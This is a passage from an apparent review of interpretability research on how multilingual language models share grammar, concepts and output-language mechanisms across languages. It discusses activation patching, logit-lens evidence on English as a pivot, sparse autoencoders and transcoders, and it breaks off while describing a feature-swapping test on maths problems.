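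English gives better evidence because it inflects the verb in only two of the four contrasts, "I" versus "he" and "he" versus "they". In all six models, English was more similar to the inflecting languages in these two contrasts than in the other two. The difference was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1, and smaller in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The language, its script and its training text are the same in every contrast, so none of these can explain the difference.

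The contrasts themselves are also unlikely to explain it. Among the inflecting languages, the average minimal-pair correlation is 0.586 both for the two contrasts where the English verb changes and for the two where it doesn't. Noise may still be a problem, because the heads have less to restore in English prompts where the verb doesn't change.

The attention patterns are consistent with a role in agreement. Gidi and colleagues measured where the 20 highest-scoring heads attend when the model is about to choose the ending. In inflecting languages, an average of 0.288 of their attention went to the pronoun under minimal-pair recovery and 0.291 under target-logit recovery. In non-inflecting languages, the share was 0.177.

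The attention profiles of shared heads have a similarity of about 0.93, but a high value is expected because most of the attention goes to the rest of the prompt in every language. Cosine similarity, a common measure for such profiles, would be about 0.98 even between the average profiles for inflecting and non-inflecting languages.

The study tests only attention heads, although in Gemma 2B an MLP neuron turns the number signal into a verb. The prompts look like entries in a grammar book, so the model may use different heads in ordinary sentences. Keeping only correct answers makes the circuits easier to compare but excludes the cases where a language's circuit fails, which may be where languages differ most. Because the scores are absolute values, they don't show when a head has opposite effects in two languages.

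### Using one language's direction in another

A model can use the same attention head for two languages but represent grammatical number differently in each. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests for a common representation with distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the residual stream that controls a chosen feature, such as the number of the subject.

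It starts with two sentences that differ only in that feature, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Let b be the residual stream at some position and layer for the singular sentence, and s the residual stream at the same place for the plural one. For a direction a of length 1, the method replaces b with

b_new = b + [(s · a) − (b · a)] a

If b · a is −2 and s · a is 3, this adds 5a to b. The new vector has the plural sentence's value along a and is otherwise unchanged. Training adjusts a until this swap makes the model predict "are" instead of "is". Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each language, layer and position, in 100 steps of four examples each, and tested each one on 100 new sentence pairs.

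They then used the direction learned in one language to swap values between two sentences in another. When they tested an English direction in Italian, for example, both b and s came from Italian sentences. This test is broader than the English–Spanish steering experiment in Gemma but slightly weaker. If plural subjects had high values along the direction in English and low values in Italian, swapping the values would still work, whereas adding the English plural direction would push the Italian verb toward the singular.

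The experiments covered 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three constructions. The first construction was subject-verb agreement, and the second was pronoun gender, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she". The third was the difference between "I know that she saw", which needs an object, and "I know what she saw", which doesn't.

Directions worked across languages significantly better than two controls in every model and construction. One control used the direction on a different construction, and the other kept the sentences but measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give". Directions for number also worked on verbs absent from the training examples, such as "has" and "have", so they don't depend on particular verbs. For the object construction, results with new words were mostly not significantly better than with unrelated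 words.

Language family predicted transfer poorly. For subject-verb agreement, transfer within a family was significantly better than transfer in general in all four models at the preposition, but in only two models at the subject and one at the second noun. For the object construction, the difference was not significant.

Grammatical distance predicted transfer much better. Boguraev and colleagues calculated it from a database that records features such as word order. Transfer fell as distance increased at all nine positions they tested, three in each construction. Languages grammatically close to many others tended to be good sources and recipients of transfer, but this adds little independent evidence because it almost follows from the relationship between transfer and distance.

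### Learning English after another language

Existing models are trained on much more text in some languages than in others. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, avoided this imbalance by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. Each model learned English and one of 15 other languages, from German to Japanese, with a sample of one billion tokens per language. Training lasted 64,000 steps. The researchers introduced English at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps, and the model trained on both languages from then on.

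In each model, the study identified the 5% of units in each attention and MLP component that most consistently responded more to grammatical English sentences than to ungrammatical ones. It then counted how many of these "grammar neurons" each pair of models shared. The study therefore compares English grammar across models, such as one that learned German first and one that learned Korean first. It doesn't measure how much English and German overlap within one model.

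Separately trained models can match by chance, so Issam and colleagues ran the same search on untrained models with the same random seeds and controlled for the overlap found there when computing their correlations.

When English was present from the start, the grammatical distance between the two other languages did not correlate significantly with neuron overlap. When English was added after 16,000 steps, the correlation was −0.23, so models whose first languages had similar grammars shared more English grammar neurons. The correlation was strongest, at −0.37, when English was added after 48,000 steps and each English test sentence followed its translation into the first language. Models trained only on English showed no significant correlation, so the tokenizers are unlikely to explain the effect.

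These relationships are weak. A rank correlation of −0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranks. The 105 pairs come from only 15 languages, so they are not independent, and the usual significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Still, the results suggest that a model's first language affects which neurons it later uses for English grammar.

### Why some languages share more than others

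Languages with similar grammar often also share ancestry, script and vocabulary. Boguraev and colleagues compared grammatical distance with overlap in tokens, overlap in a second database of grammatical features, and the proportion of words with a common origin. These measures all correlated with one another, and there were too few languages to estimate their separate effects. A study can isolate the effect of one feature only if it varies that feature and keeps the others as constant as possible.

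| Explanation | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Same grammatical operation | One language, with and without the operation |
| Language family | Related languages of which only some inflect the verb |
| Script | The same language written in two scripts |
| Shared vocabulary | Languages with similar grammar but few or no shared tokens |
| Amount of training text | Models trained on chosen amounts of text |

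The shift in English fits the design in the first row and supports the idea that sharing depends on the operation. But the operation can't explain everything. All 12 languages in the subject-verb test by Boguraev and colleagues mark number on the verb, yet transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammars. Perhaps the operation determines whether a model needs the agreement heads, while grammatical similarity affects how closely two languages match in using them.

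Several studies find more overlap within language families. For example, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that related languages share more of their language-specific neurons than unrelated ones do. But related languages usually have similar grammars and vocabularies, so this doesn't show that ancestry itself matters. Comparing Icelandic with Swedish and Finnish would be a better test. Icelandic and Finnish both inflect the verb for person but belong to different families, while Swedish is related to Icelandic but doesn't inflect the verb for person. Icelandic heads should match Swedish ones better if family matters most, and Finnish ones better if the agreement operation does. The data of Gidi and colleagues include all three languages, though the Swedish scores would have to be reliable enough for the comparison.

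Script strongly affects which neurons respond mainly to one language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found such neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, then rewrote the test sentences in the Latin alphabet and searched again. For languages such as Hindi, the old and new sets usually had a Jaccard similarity below 0.3. The new sets also shared almost no neurons with the English set. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the sets much less, with similarities often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

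This experiment doesn't test agreement. Its search also tends to select neurons that respond to whatever makes a language's text distinctive, including its script. Rewriting Hindi in another script makes it less familiar to the model, so the effect of the script is hard to separate from the effect of unfamiliar text.

Issam and colleagues solved the second problem by training new models on romanised text in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Placing a translation before an English test sentence corrected wrong answers more often when the models had learned the translation's language in Latin script. The grammar was the same in both versions, so script seems to affect how much one language helps with another. However, they measured answers rather than shared neurons, and romanisation also lets the two languages share more tokens.

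Boguraev and colleagues found transfer above the controls even between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be necessary for sharing, though they may increase it.

The evidence on whether the amount of training text matters is mixed. Stańczak and colleagues found that languages with more text had much more neuron overlap. Boguraev and colleagues found that the amount of text had little effect in mGPT, the only one of their models with open training data, but their results differ by construction. The correlation between a language's amount of text and its average transfer was 0.23 for subject-verb agreement, 0.20 for the object construction and 0.72 for pronoun gender. With 13 languages, a correlation stronger than 0.55 in either direction would occur by chance only about one time in twenty, so the pronoun result deserves more attention than their conclusion gives it.

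The choice of languages may explain part of the disagreement. Most of the languages in the mGPT test have plenty of text, and a correlation tends to be weaker when the amounts vary little. Gidi and colleagues also excluded languages that a model handled badly, so their results can't show what happens when a model has seen very little of a language. They found that the similarity between languages tended to increase as BLOOM-1.7B trained, from 1,000 to 300,000 steps, while instruction tuning had no consistent effect.

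Issam and colleagues used the same amount of text for all 15 first languages, and grammatical distance still predicted neuron overlap, so differences in the amount of text can't explain their results. But the overlap also depended on when English entered training, and a later start meant less training on English. Separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount would require models that start English at different times but train on the same amount of it.

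## Moving a concept from one language's prompt into another's

Grammatical number has only two values in languages such as English and Spanish, so a fairly crude signal could carry it from one to the other. Transferring the meaning of a word is a harder test. If a model represents the concept of a book the same way in every language, copying the activation for the German "Buch" into a prompt that asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon" should make the model output the Chinese word for "book".

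### Books, lemons and four possible answers

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt contains five example translations followed by a word to translate. An English-to-French prompt, for example, ends with the word "cloud" and an opening quotation mark, and the model should continue with "nuage". The researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin an accepted translation.

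The first experiment used pairs of prompts that differ in both concept and output language. For example, the source prompt translates "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the residual stream after a single layer, at the final position of the source prompt, into the same layer at the final position of the target prompt. The model could then give either concept in either output language, making four possible answers. The table shows which answer dominated across 200 such pairs.

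| Layer copied | Answer | What the copied vector supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Output language only |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Output language and concept |

In the middle row, the copied vector makes the model write Italian but doesn't yet contain "book", so later layers take the concept from the French word for "lemon", which is still in the prompt. This means that at the final position, the model determines the output language several layers before it determines the concept.

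Layers 0 to 11 seem to hold only information about the format of the prompt. Copying from these layers did no harm even when the source prompt paired random words in random languages and so implied no output language.

The two steps are less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The stage at which the model answers "lemon" in Italian was smaller in these models, so they probably work out the language and the concept in overlapping layers.

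### Averaging a concept over several languages

The fourth answer, "book" in Chinese, never dominated. Copying the final position can't easily produce it, because by the time the vector contains "book" it also contains the instruction to write Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated, and replaced the residual stream there from a chosen layer onwards. The final position kept its instruction to write Chinese but received the concept "book" from the patched token. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, as long as the patch began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the final position already contained the concept "lemon".

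The model might use the same code for "book" in every language and store information about the language separately. Or it might use a different code in each language and have a separate procedure for translating between each pair of languages.

To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept over five prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. With a single code, the activation for language i is a concept part plus a language part, and the average is

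(1/5) Σ_i (z_book + z_i) = z_book + (1/5) Σ_i z_i

Averaging raised the probability of the right Chinese word, both in this model and in five others, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. If the languages share a code for the concept, the average keeps the concept part at full strength while the language parts blur together. With separate codes, the average would mix five codes and match none of the translation procedures, so translation should get worse.

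Averaging over five sets of examples for the same language pair, German to Italian, gave no such improvement, so the gain depends on combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which the other languages outvote one where the model represents a word badly.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Chinese was one of the five input languages, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the Chinese word itself. Separate codes for each language could also produce the same result. Suppose the model stores "book" along five unrelated directions, one for each language, and later layers add the signals along all five. The average has a fifth of the usual strength along each direction, so the sum has full strength. The result is therefore evidence against separate codes that interfere with one another, but it can't rule out every arrangement of separate codes.

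Comparing the vectors directly helps with the second weakness. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, 2025) computed vectors for the same concepts from sentences in different languages. The vectors were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, which wouldn't happen if each language used an unrelated direction. Part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences.

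### A larger test, with the target languages left out

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, dealt with the first weakness by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over 42 language pairs drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. They used 256 pairs of concepts and required the whole word to be right, since a correct first token can still lead to a wrong word, as with "organ" and "organizer".

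They tested EuroLLM-1.7B at 26 points during its training. For most language pairs, inserting the averaged concept gave translations at least as accurate as ordinary translation, even early in training. The benefit was largest when the output language was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which had the least training text of the three.

Native speakers then labelled the outputs, and their labels show that some of the improvement is not better translation. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model chose "avocado", while the patched model chose "attorney", the answer in the dataset, because averaging over languages that use different words for the two meanings had removed the ambiguity. In another case, the unpatched model copied the French "tour", and the patched model wrote "tower". These cases weaken the claim that averaging improves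 the model's ability to translate, but they are still good evidence of transfer, because the meaning "attorney" came from prompts that contained neither French nor English.

The method worked less well for rare words. With French and Spanish inputs, patching produced more errors on the rarest concepts than ordinary translation did. Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, and Dumas and colleagues used nouns that are easy to picture. Neither study shows what happens to a concept that has a word in only one language, such as the feeling of being alone in the woods ("Waldeinsamkeit" in German).

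Translation prompts might also encourage a model to build representations that work in any language. Dumas and colleagues tested this possibility by inserting averaged concept representations into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those the model wrote when the prompt contained the word itself, or slightly closer.

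*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) moved concepts between languages without copying any activations. The researchers recorded which experts, or blocks of neurons, handled Chinese words about religion, then steered 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", towards the same experts. English religious words became 7.1 times as likely as with randomly chosen experts. The same method made English words about money 3.6 times as likely, but the text the model wrote barely changed.

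### English words in the middle layers

A shared representation of concepts may be closer to some languages than to others. Most large models learn mainly from English text, so the shared representation might in practice be English.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested whether Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English, uses English internally when working in other languages. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream from a middle layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the first 40 gave nothing readable, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated after that. English also appeared before Chinese when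 the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, with no English in the prompt.

One interpretation is that the model uses English as a literal pivot language, translating the input into English words, working with those, and then translating the result. Wendler and colleagues prefer another interpretation, in which the middle layers represent concepts in a space that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They point out that most of the residual stream in these layers lies in directions that have little effect on token scores, so the logit lens misses most of what the stream contains.

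The logit lens can make a small bias towards English look like complete dominance, even when the model has not selected an English word. If a concept vector gives "flower" a logit of 5 and the Chinese word a logit of 3, then "flower" gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the Chinese word, or 88% of their combined probability.

The two interpretations make different predictions:

| Test | English words as pivot | Neutral space closer to English |
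|---|---|---|
| Insert a concept averaged over other languages | Works worse than a concept from English | Can work as well |
| Read the same layer with different methods | English each time | The answer may depend on the method |
| Translate a word whose English equivalent is ambiguous | The wrong meaning sometimes appears | The meaning stays intact |

The third test could use the French word "chauve-souris", which means the animal called a bat in English. A model that translated it into German by way of the English word might sometimes produce "Schläger", a bat for hitting balls, instead of "Fledermaus", the animal.

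### Evidence on the pivot

Schut and colleagues argue that language models use an English-centred representation space. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. The English equivalents that appeared were mostly nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, they seldom appeared for words such as articles and prepositions, so the models probably don't generate the complete sentence in English first.

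Schut and colleagues also added topic vectors to the models' activations to make the models write about a chosen subject. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They reason that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. The result is good evidence against a space that treats all languages alike. But a shared space biased towards English would give the same result, and English vectors may be more precise because the models have seen more English.

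Körner and colleagues' patching results support the neutral space. When EuroLLM answered in Chinese or Russian, patching in a concept from an English prompt worked no better than patching in one averaged over other languages, and sometimes worked worse. If the model relied on the English word, the English concept should have worked better. However, the English concept came from one language pair and the average from dozens, so averaging may have hidden an advantage for English.

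The training text affects how prominent English is in a model. When the output language was English, concepts from English prompts had a larger advantage in OLMo-2 7B, which learned from a corpus meant to be English, than in EuroLLM or the multilingual model Apertus. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models trained mainly on Japanese defaulted to Japanese instead of English. English may therefore be prominent only because most models learn from so much of it. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites evidence that shared representations form largely regardless of the mix of languages in the training text, so models trained without English are an important test.

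The finding that the middle layers are in English also depends partly on the use of the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same activations. The ordinary logit lens showed a lot of English. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before converting its activations into token scores, mostly showed the languages of the task, and so did a method that compares each activation with typical activations for text in each language. However, the tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it could erase a real English stage.

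*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar effect in models that process images and sound. Their middle layers can also be interpreted using the dominant training language, even though an image contains no words to translate. This fits a concept space biased towards English better than it fits word-by-word translation.

The most recent evidence comes from patching whole sentences. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) selected texts that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activations at the final prompt position from the good run into the bad one, then repeated this with a good run on an unrelated text. When the good run translated into English, patching at layers 15 and 16 of 34 switched the output to English, and the unrelated text worked just as well. Content began to transfer only at layer 17. In a separate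 four-choice reading test, copying from the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy stayed near chance when copying from another question. The choice of a specific non-English language came at layer 24.

English therefore appears at the final position before the content does, and in the same form for every text, whereas an English translation would differ from text to text. English behaves like a default output setting that the model later overrides if it has to write in another language. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their patches cover only the final position, though, so the model could still have used English-like representations while reading the text.

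This order differs from the one in Llama 2, where the model determined the output language, Italian, before the concept. The tasks and models also differ, and Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the concept first and the language second, so there may be no general order. The evidence favours a shared concept space biased towards the main training language, but an experiment with ambiguous English words would test more directly whether the model translates literally through English.

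### Heads that carry the output language

If languages share concepts, something else has to determine which language the model writes in. In translation, language heads do this, and Lasnier and colleagues found that they are largely separate from the translation heads, which preserve the meaning. The top 5% of heads for each function had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.13, though random lists of that length would give about 0.03.

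They also tested whether the two functions can be combined freely. They averaged the outputs of each set of heads over example translations to get meaning vectors and language vectors, then added these to a prompt that mentioned neither translation nor any language. The model translated the sentence, and the language vectors determined which language it wrote in. It translated about equally well when the meaning vectors came from a different pair of languages, except for languages such as Wolof that it handles poorly.

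Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for heads that carry information about the output language when a model continues ordinary text instead of translating it. They studied the 1B, 8B and 24B versions of Gaperon, a family of models trained mainly on English and French. They split each of 1,000 English passages into an opening of 20 to 100 words and a continuation, and had another model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

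To find the heads for German, they gave the model an English opening and measured the probability of the first token of the German continuation. They then replaced one head's output with its average over all the German openings and measured again. The average contains little information about any particular passage, so if the replacement raises the probability, the head mostly carries information about the language.

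At most ten heads stood out in each case, mainly in the later layers. In the 8B model, the top-ten lists for any two of the four languages shared five to eight heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 to 0.67). Random lists would have a similarity below 0.01. The 1B and 24B models also reused many of the same heads across languages. French overlapped least with the other languages, perhaps because the training data contained enough French for the models to develop some French-specific heads.

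Every comparison was with English, so a head that appears on all four lists may signal only "this is not English", which would make the first French, German, Italian and Spanish tokens more likely. Copying outputs between French and German openings would show whether the heads distinguish those two languages. The top language head in the translation study does give different outputs for most target languages. That study also included Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, whereas the four languages here all use the Latin alphabet and are fairly closely related.

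Even the choice of language may therefore depend on shared heads that write one vector for German and another for Italian. These heads differ from the retrieval-transition heads, which connect words in the prompt with their equivalents in the output language. Removing a model's top "German" heads to stop it from writing German would probably damage its Italian and Spanish too. Changing the vector that the heads write would control the language more selectively.

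## Sparse features and models trained on chosen language mixtures

Attention heads and neurons are both coarse units for comparing languages. One head can carry a different signal for each language, and one neuron can serve several unrelated purposes. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. That neuron could matter in both English and Korean without doing the same job in each, and switching it off would also disturb the model's handling of citations.

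Models probably represent more concepts than they have neurons, which would explain why each neuron takes part in representing several. Recent studies therefore compare languages by features, which are directions in the model's activations that ideally stand for one concept each.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features. For a residual stream vector x,

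x = b + Σ_i f_i v_i + ε

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. The SAE has many more features than x has entries, but only a few are active at once. In the simplest version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features.

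Suppose that x has two entries and the SAE has learned three features: "plural" with direction (1, 0), "past tense" with direction (0, 1) and "question" with direction (0.6, 0.8). If x is (1.8, 2.5), the SAE can approximate it as 3 × (0.6, 0.8), with only "question" active and an error of (0, 0.1). A researcher who looked at the two entries separately would see large values in both and might conclude that the word was a plural in the past tense.

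### Grammar features in Llama and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a model trained on over 90% English text, and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. They used grammatically labeled sentences in Aya's 23 languages to train a classifier for each combination of language and property, such as past tense in Turkish. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 features with the largest effect on each classifier.

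For the same property, the lists from different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as Jaccard similarity. Two lists of 32 with that overlap have about 21 features in common, whereas two random lists from an SAE with about 33,000 features would have any in common only about 3% of the time. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The multilingual features for two different properties overlapped by 14% on average, so the sharing is fairly specific to each property. The features for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 41%, probably because many languages mark both in one word, such as the French "il".

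Switching off every feature that was on at least two languages' lists reduced the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a small set of very widely shared features accounts for most of this effect. However, they ranked the features by the strength of their effect as well as by the number of languages, so switching off this quarter may have reduced accuracy so much partly because it contained the strongest features.

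The more important test is whether the features also change what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set one feature to a multiple of its highest observed value. They counted how many of 64 translations changed as intended, for instance from present to past tense. Setting one feature was often enough to make the intended change, though not for every property, and it seldom changed other grammatical properties.

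The same feature can control tense or number in several languages. But Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the feature's strength for each property and language, often beyond the levels the model produces naturally, and some settings made the model write nonsense.

The overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya for most properties, which suggests that shared grammar features don't require a balanced mix of languages. The two models also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would vary only the language mix.

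### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder does part of this by imitating an MLP. It reads the MLP's input, activates a few features, and uses them to predict the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

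z_l = ReLU(W_enc^l · h_l + b_enc^l)

m̂_k = Σ_{l ≤ k} W_dec^{l→k} · z_l + b_dec^k

Here h_l is the input to the MLP in layer l, z_l holds the activations of that layer's features, and m̂_k is the predicted output of the MLP in layer k. The W's and b's are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative values into zero.

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace a model's answer back to the words of one prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, keeps the attention patterns from the original run fixed, and adds error nodes for the part of the MLP output that the transcoders don't reproduce. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to that feature's activation times the connection strength.

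For example, a "small" feature with activation 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3 to a "large" feature. If another feature has activation 4 and a connection of −0.25, it contributes −1, so the "large" feature receives 2 in total. The finished graph leaves out features and connections with little influence on the answer.

Because the graph describes the transcoder, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing the same features in the original model and checking the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are selected successes.

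### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or the languages share a common core. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which the model completes with "grand".

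The three graphs had a similar structure. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features that promoted words for "large", and these were active in several languages. Other features, mostly near the start and end of the model, tracked the language of the prompt and promoted the word for "large" in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by replacing one group of features at a time in the original model:

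| Features removed | Features added | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | "Synonym", from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| "Small" | "Hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two experiments meet the strongest standard of sharing, because features from an English prompt worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be set to six times their activation in the English prompt, which is unnaturally strong. The output began to change at about four times the original activation in all three languages, so French and Chinese were not noticeably harder to influence than English.

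The original graphs couldn't show how "small" became "large", because they took the attention patterns as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this step for the French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved. A limited group of heads connected "small" to "large", and "opposite" features helped to direct their attention. When the researchers suppressed those features as an input to the heads, the model predicted "petit" and French synonyms such as "faible". Repeating the analysis on the English and Chinese prompts would show whether the same heads do this in all three languages.

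Lindsey and colleagues also compared whole paragraphs with their translations, because three versions of one simple prompt provide little evidence about ordinary text. For each layer, they listed the features that were active anywhere in a paragraph and calculated the Jaccard similarity between that list and the one for its translation. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. The features for a paragraph and its translation overlapped most in the middle layers and least at the start and end.

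Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for two pairs with different scripts, English and Chinese, and French and Chinese. Larger models may share more features, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model also needs its own transcoder, so part of the difference could come from the transcoders.

### Models with more English, less English and none

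In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the training mix by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages divided the rest equally. At 90% English, each of the others made up 2.5% of the text, or about 89 million tokens. The team also trained a fifth model on equal shares of the other four languages, with no English.

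All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of text in each of the five languages, and the transcoders were also trained on equal samples of each. This matters because a transcoder trained mostly on English could make any model look English-centred.

To measure how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity across languages:

H = −Σ_l p_l log p_l

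Here p_l is the share of the text sequences activating the feature that are in language l. The entropy is 0 for a feature active in only one language, log 2 (0.69) for one equally active in two, and log 5 (1.61) for one equally active in all five.

In every 12-layer model, average entropy was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so English can't be the source of its shared features. A ready-made Llama model with about a billion parameters had a broadly similar pattern. Four-layer models did not, perhaps because they have too few layers to separate the stages.

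The first version of the paper called this shared space a pivot language, meaning a common representation rather than English. The third version, from February 2026, mainly calls it a shared multilingual space, although the introduction keeps the older term. The newer term fits the results better, because "pivot language" usually suggests that a model passes through one particular language.

High entropy shows only that a feature is active in several languages. A feature for numerals or full stops would score highly even if it had nothing to do with meaning. Harrasse and colleagues therefore traced attribution graphs for individual prompts as well. When the next word was a content word, such as "seasons" after the names of all four, most features in the middle of the graph were multilingual. When it was a function word, such as "of" after "It was a piece", most of the features were language-specific.

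#### A missing step in Arabic

The training mix did affect whether some shared features became active. The model trained on 90% English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and the Arabic graph lacked a group of features that links men and women. The group appeared in Arabic when the English share was 50%. When Harrasse and colleagues added these features to the failing model's activations, it gave the right answer.

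The correction shows that the model can use these features in Arabic, but not that their absence caused the mistake. Features that link men and women probably promote the word "women" directly, and the researchers tried a range of strengths to find one that worked. They could also have added unrelated features at the same strength to check whether the correction depended on these particular features.

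Tokenization is another reason for the weak Arabic results. Despite the balanced tokenizer, 89% of the Arabic tokens in the analysis were fragments without meaning, compared with 58% of the English tokens. The first layers have to reassemble these fragments into words, which leaves less of the model for the task.

#### Late features that choose the language

In the last layers, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of all tokens in one language. These features receive information about the language from features in the first layers and directly from the tokens. Harrasse and colleagues switched off the features for the original language and added those for another, using their activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes or stronger activations. The late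 features therefore play an important part in determining the output language but don't fully determine it.

Harrasse and colleagues also report the percentage of each language's specific features that are specific to English too. On average, this rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in training went from 20% to 90%, which they interpret as convergence towards English. These percentages don't fit their definition of a language-specific feature, which requires at least half of the feature's active sequences to be in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if its active sequences were split exactly in half between them, which should be true of almost no features. The calculation must have used some other criterion, and until it is clear which one, these figures are poor evidence about the influence of English.

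### Swapping features during maths problems

Entropy and overlap measure whether features are active in several languages. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether such features are also interchangeable. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

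They trained SAEs that allow at most 128 active features at a time, then swapped feature values between two solutions to the same problem. Suppose that at some position the German solution has features A, B and C active at 4, 3 and 5, while the English solution has B, C and D active at 6, 5 and 2. The test works as follows:

1. Find the features that are active in both solutions, here B and C.
2. Give them their English values in the German vector, so that A, B and C are now 4, 6 and 5.
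3. Add back the SAE's original error, so that nothing else changes.
4. Run the rest of the model and compare its next-token probabilities just before the answer with those from the unchanged run.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ_t p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

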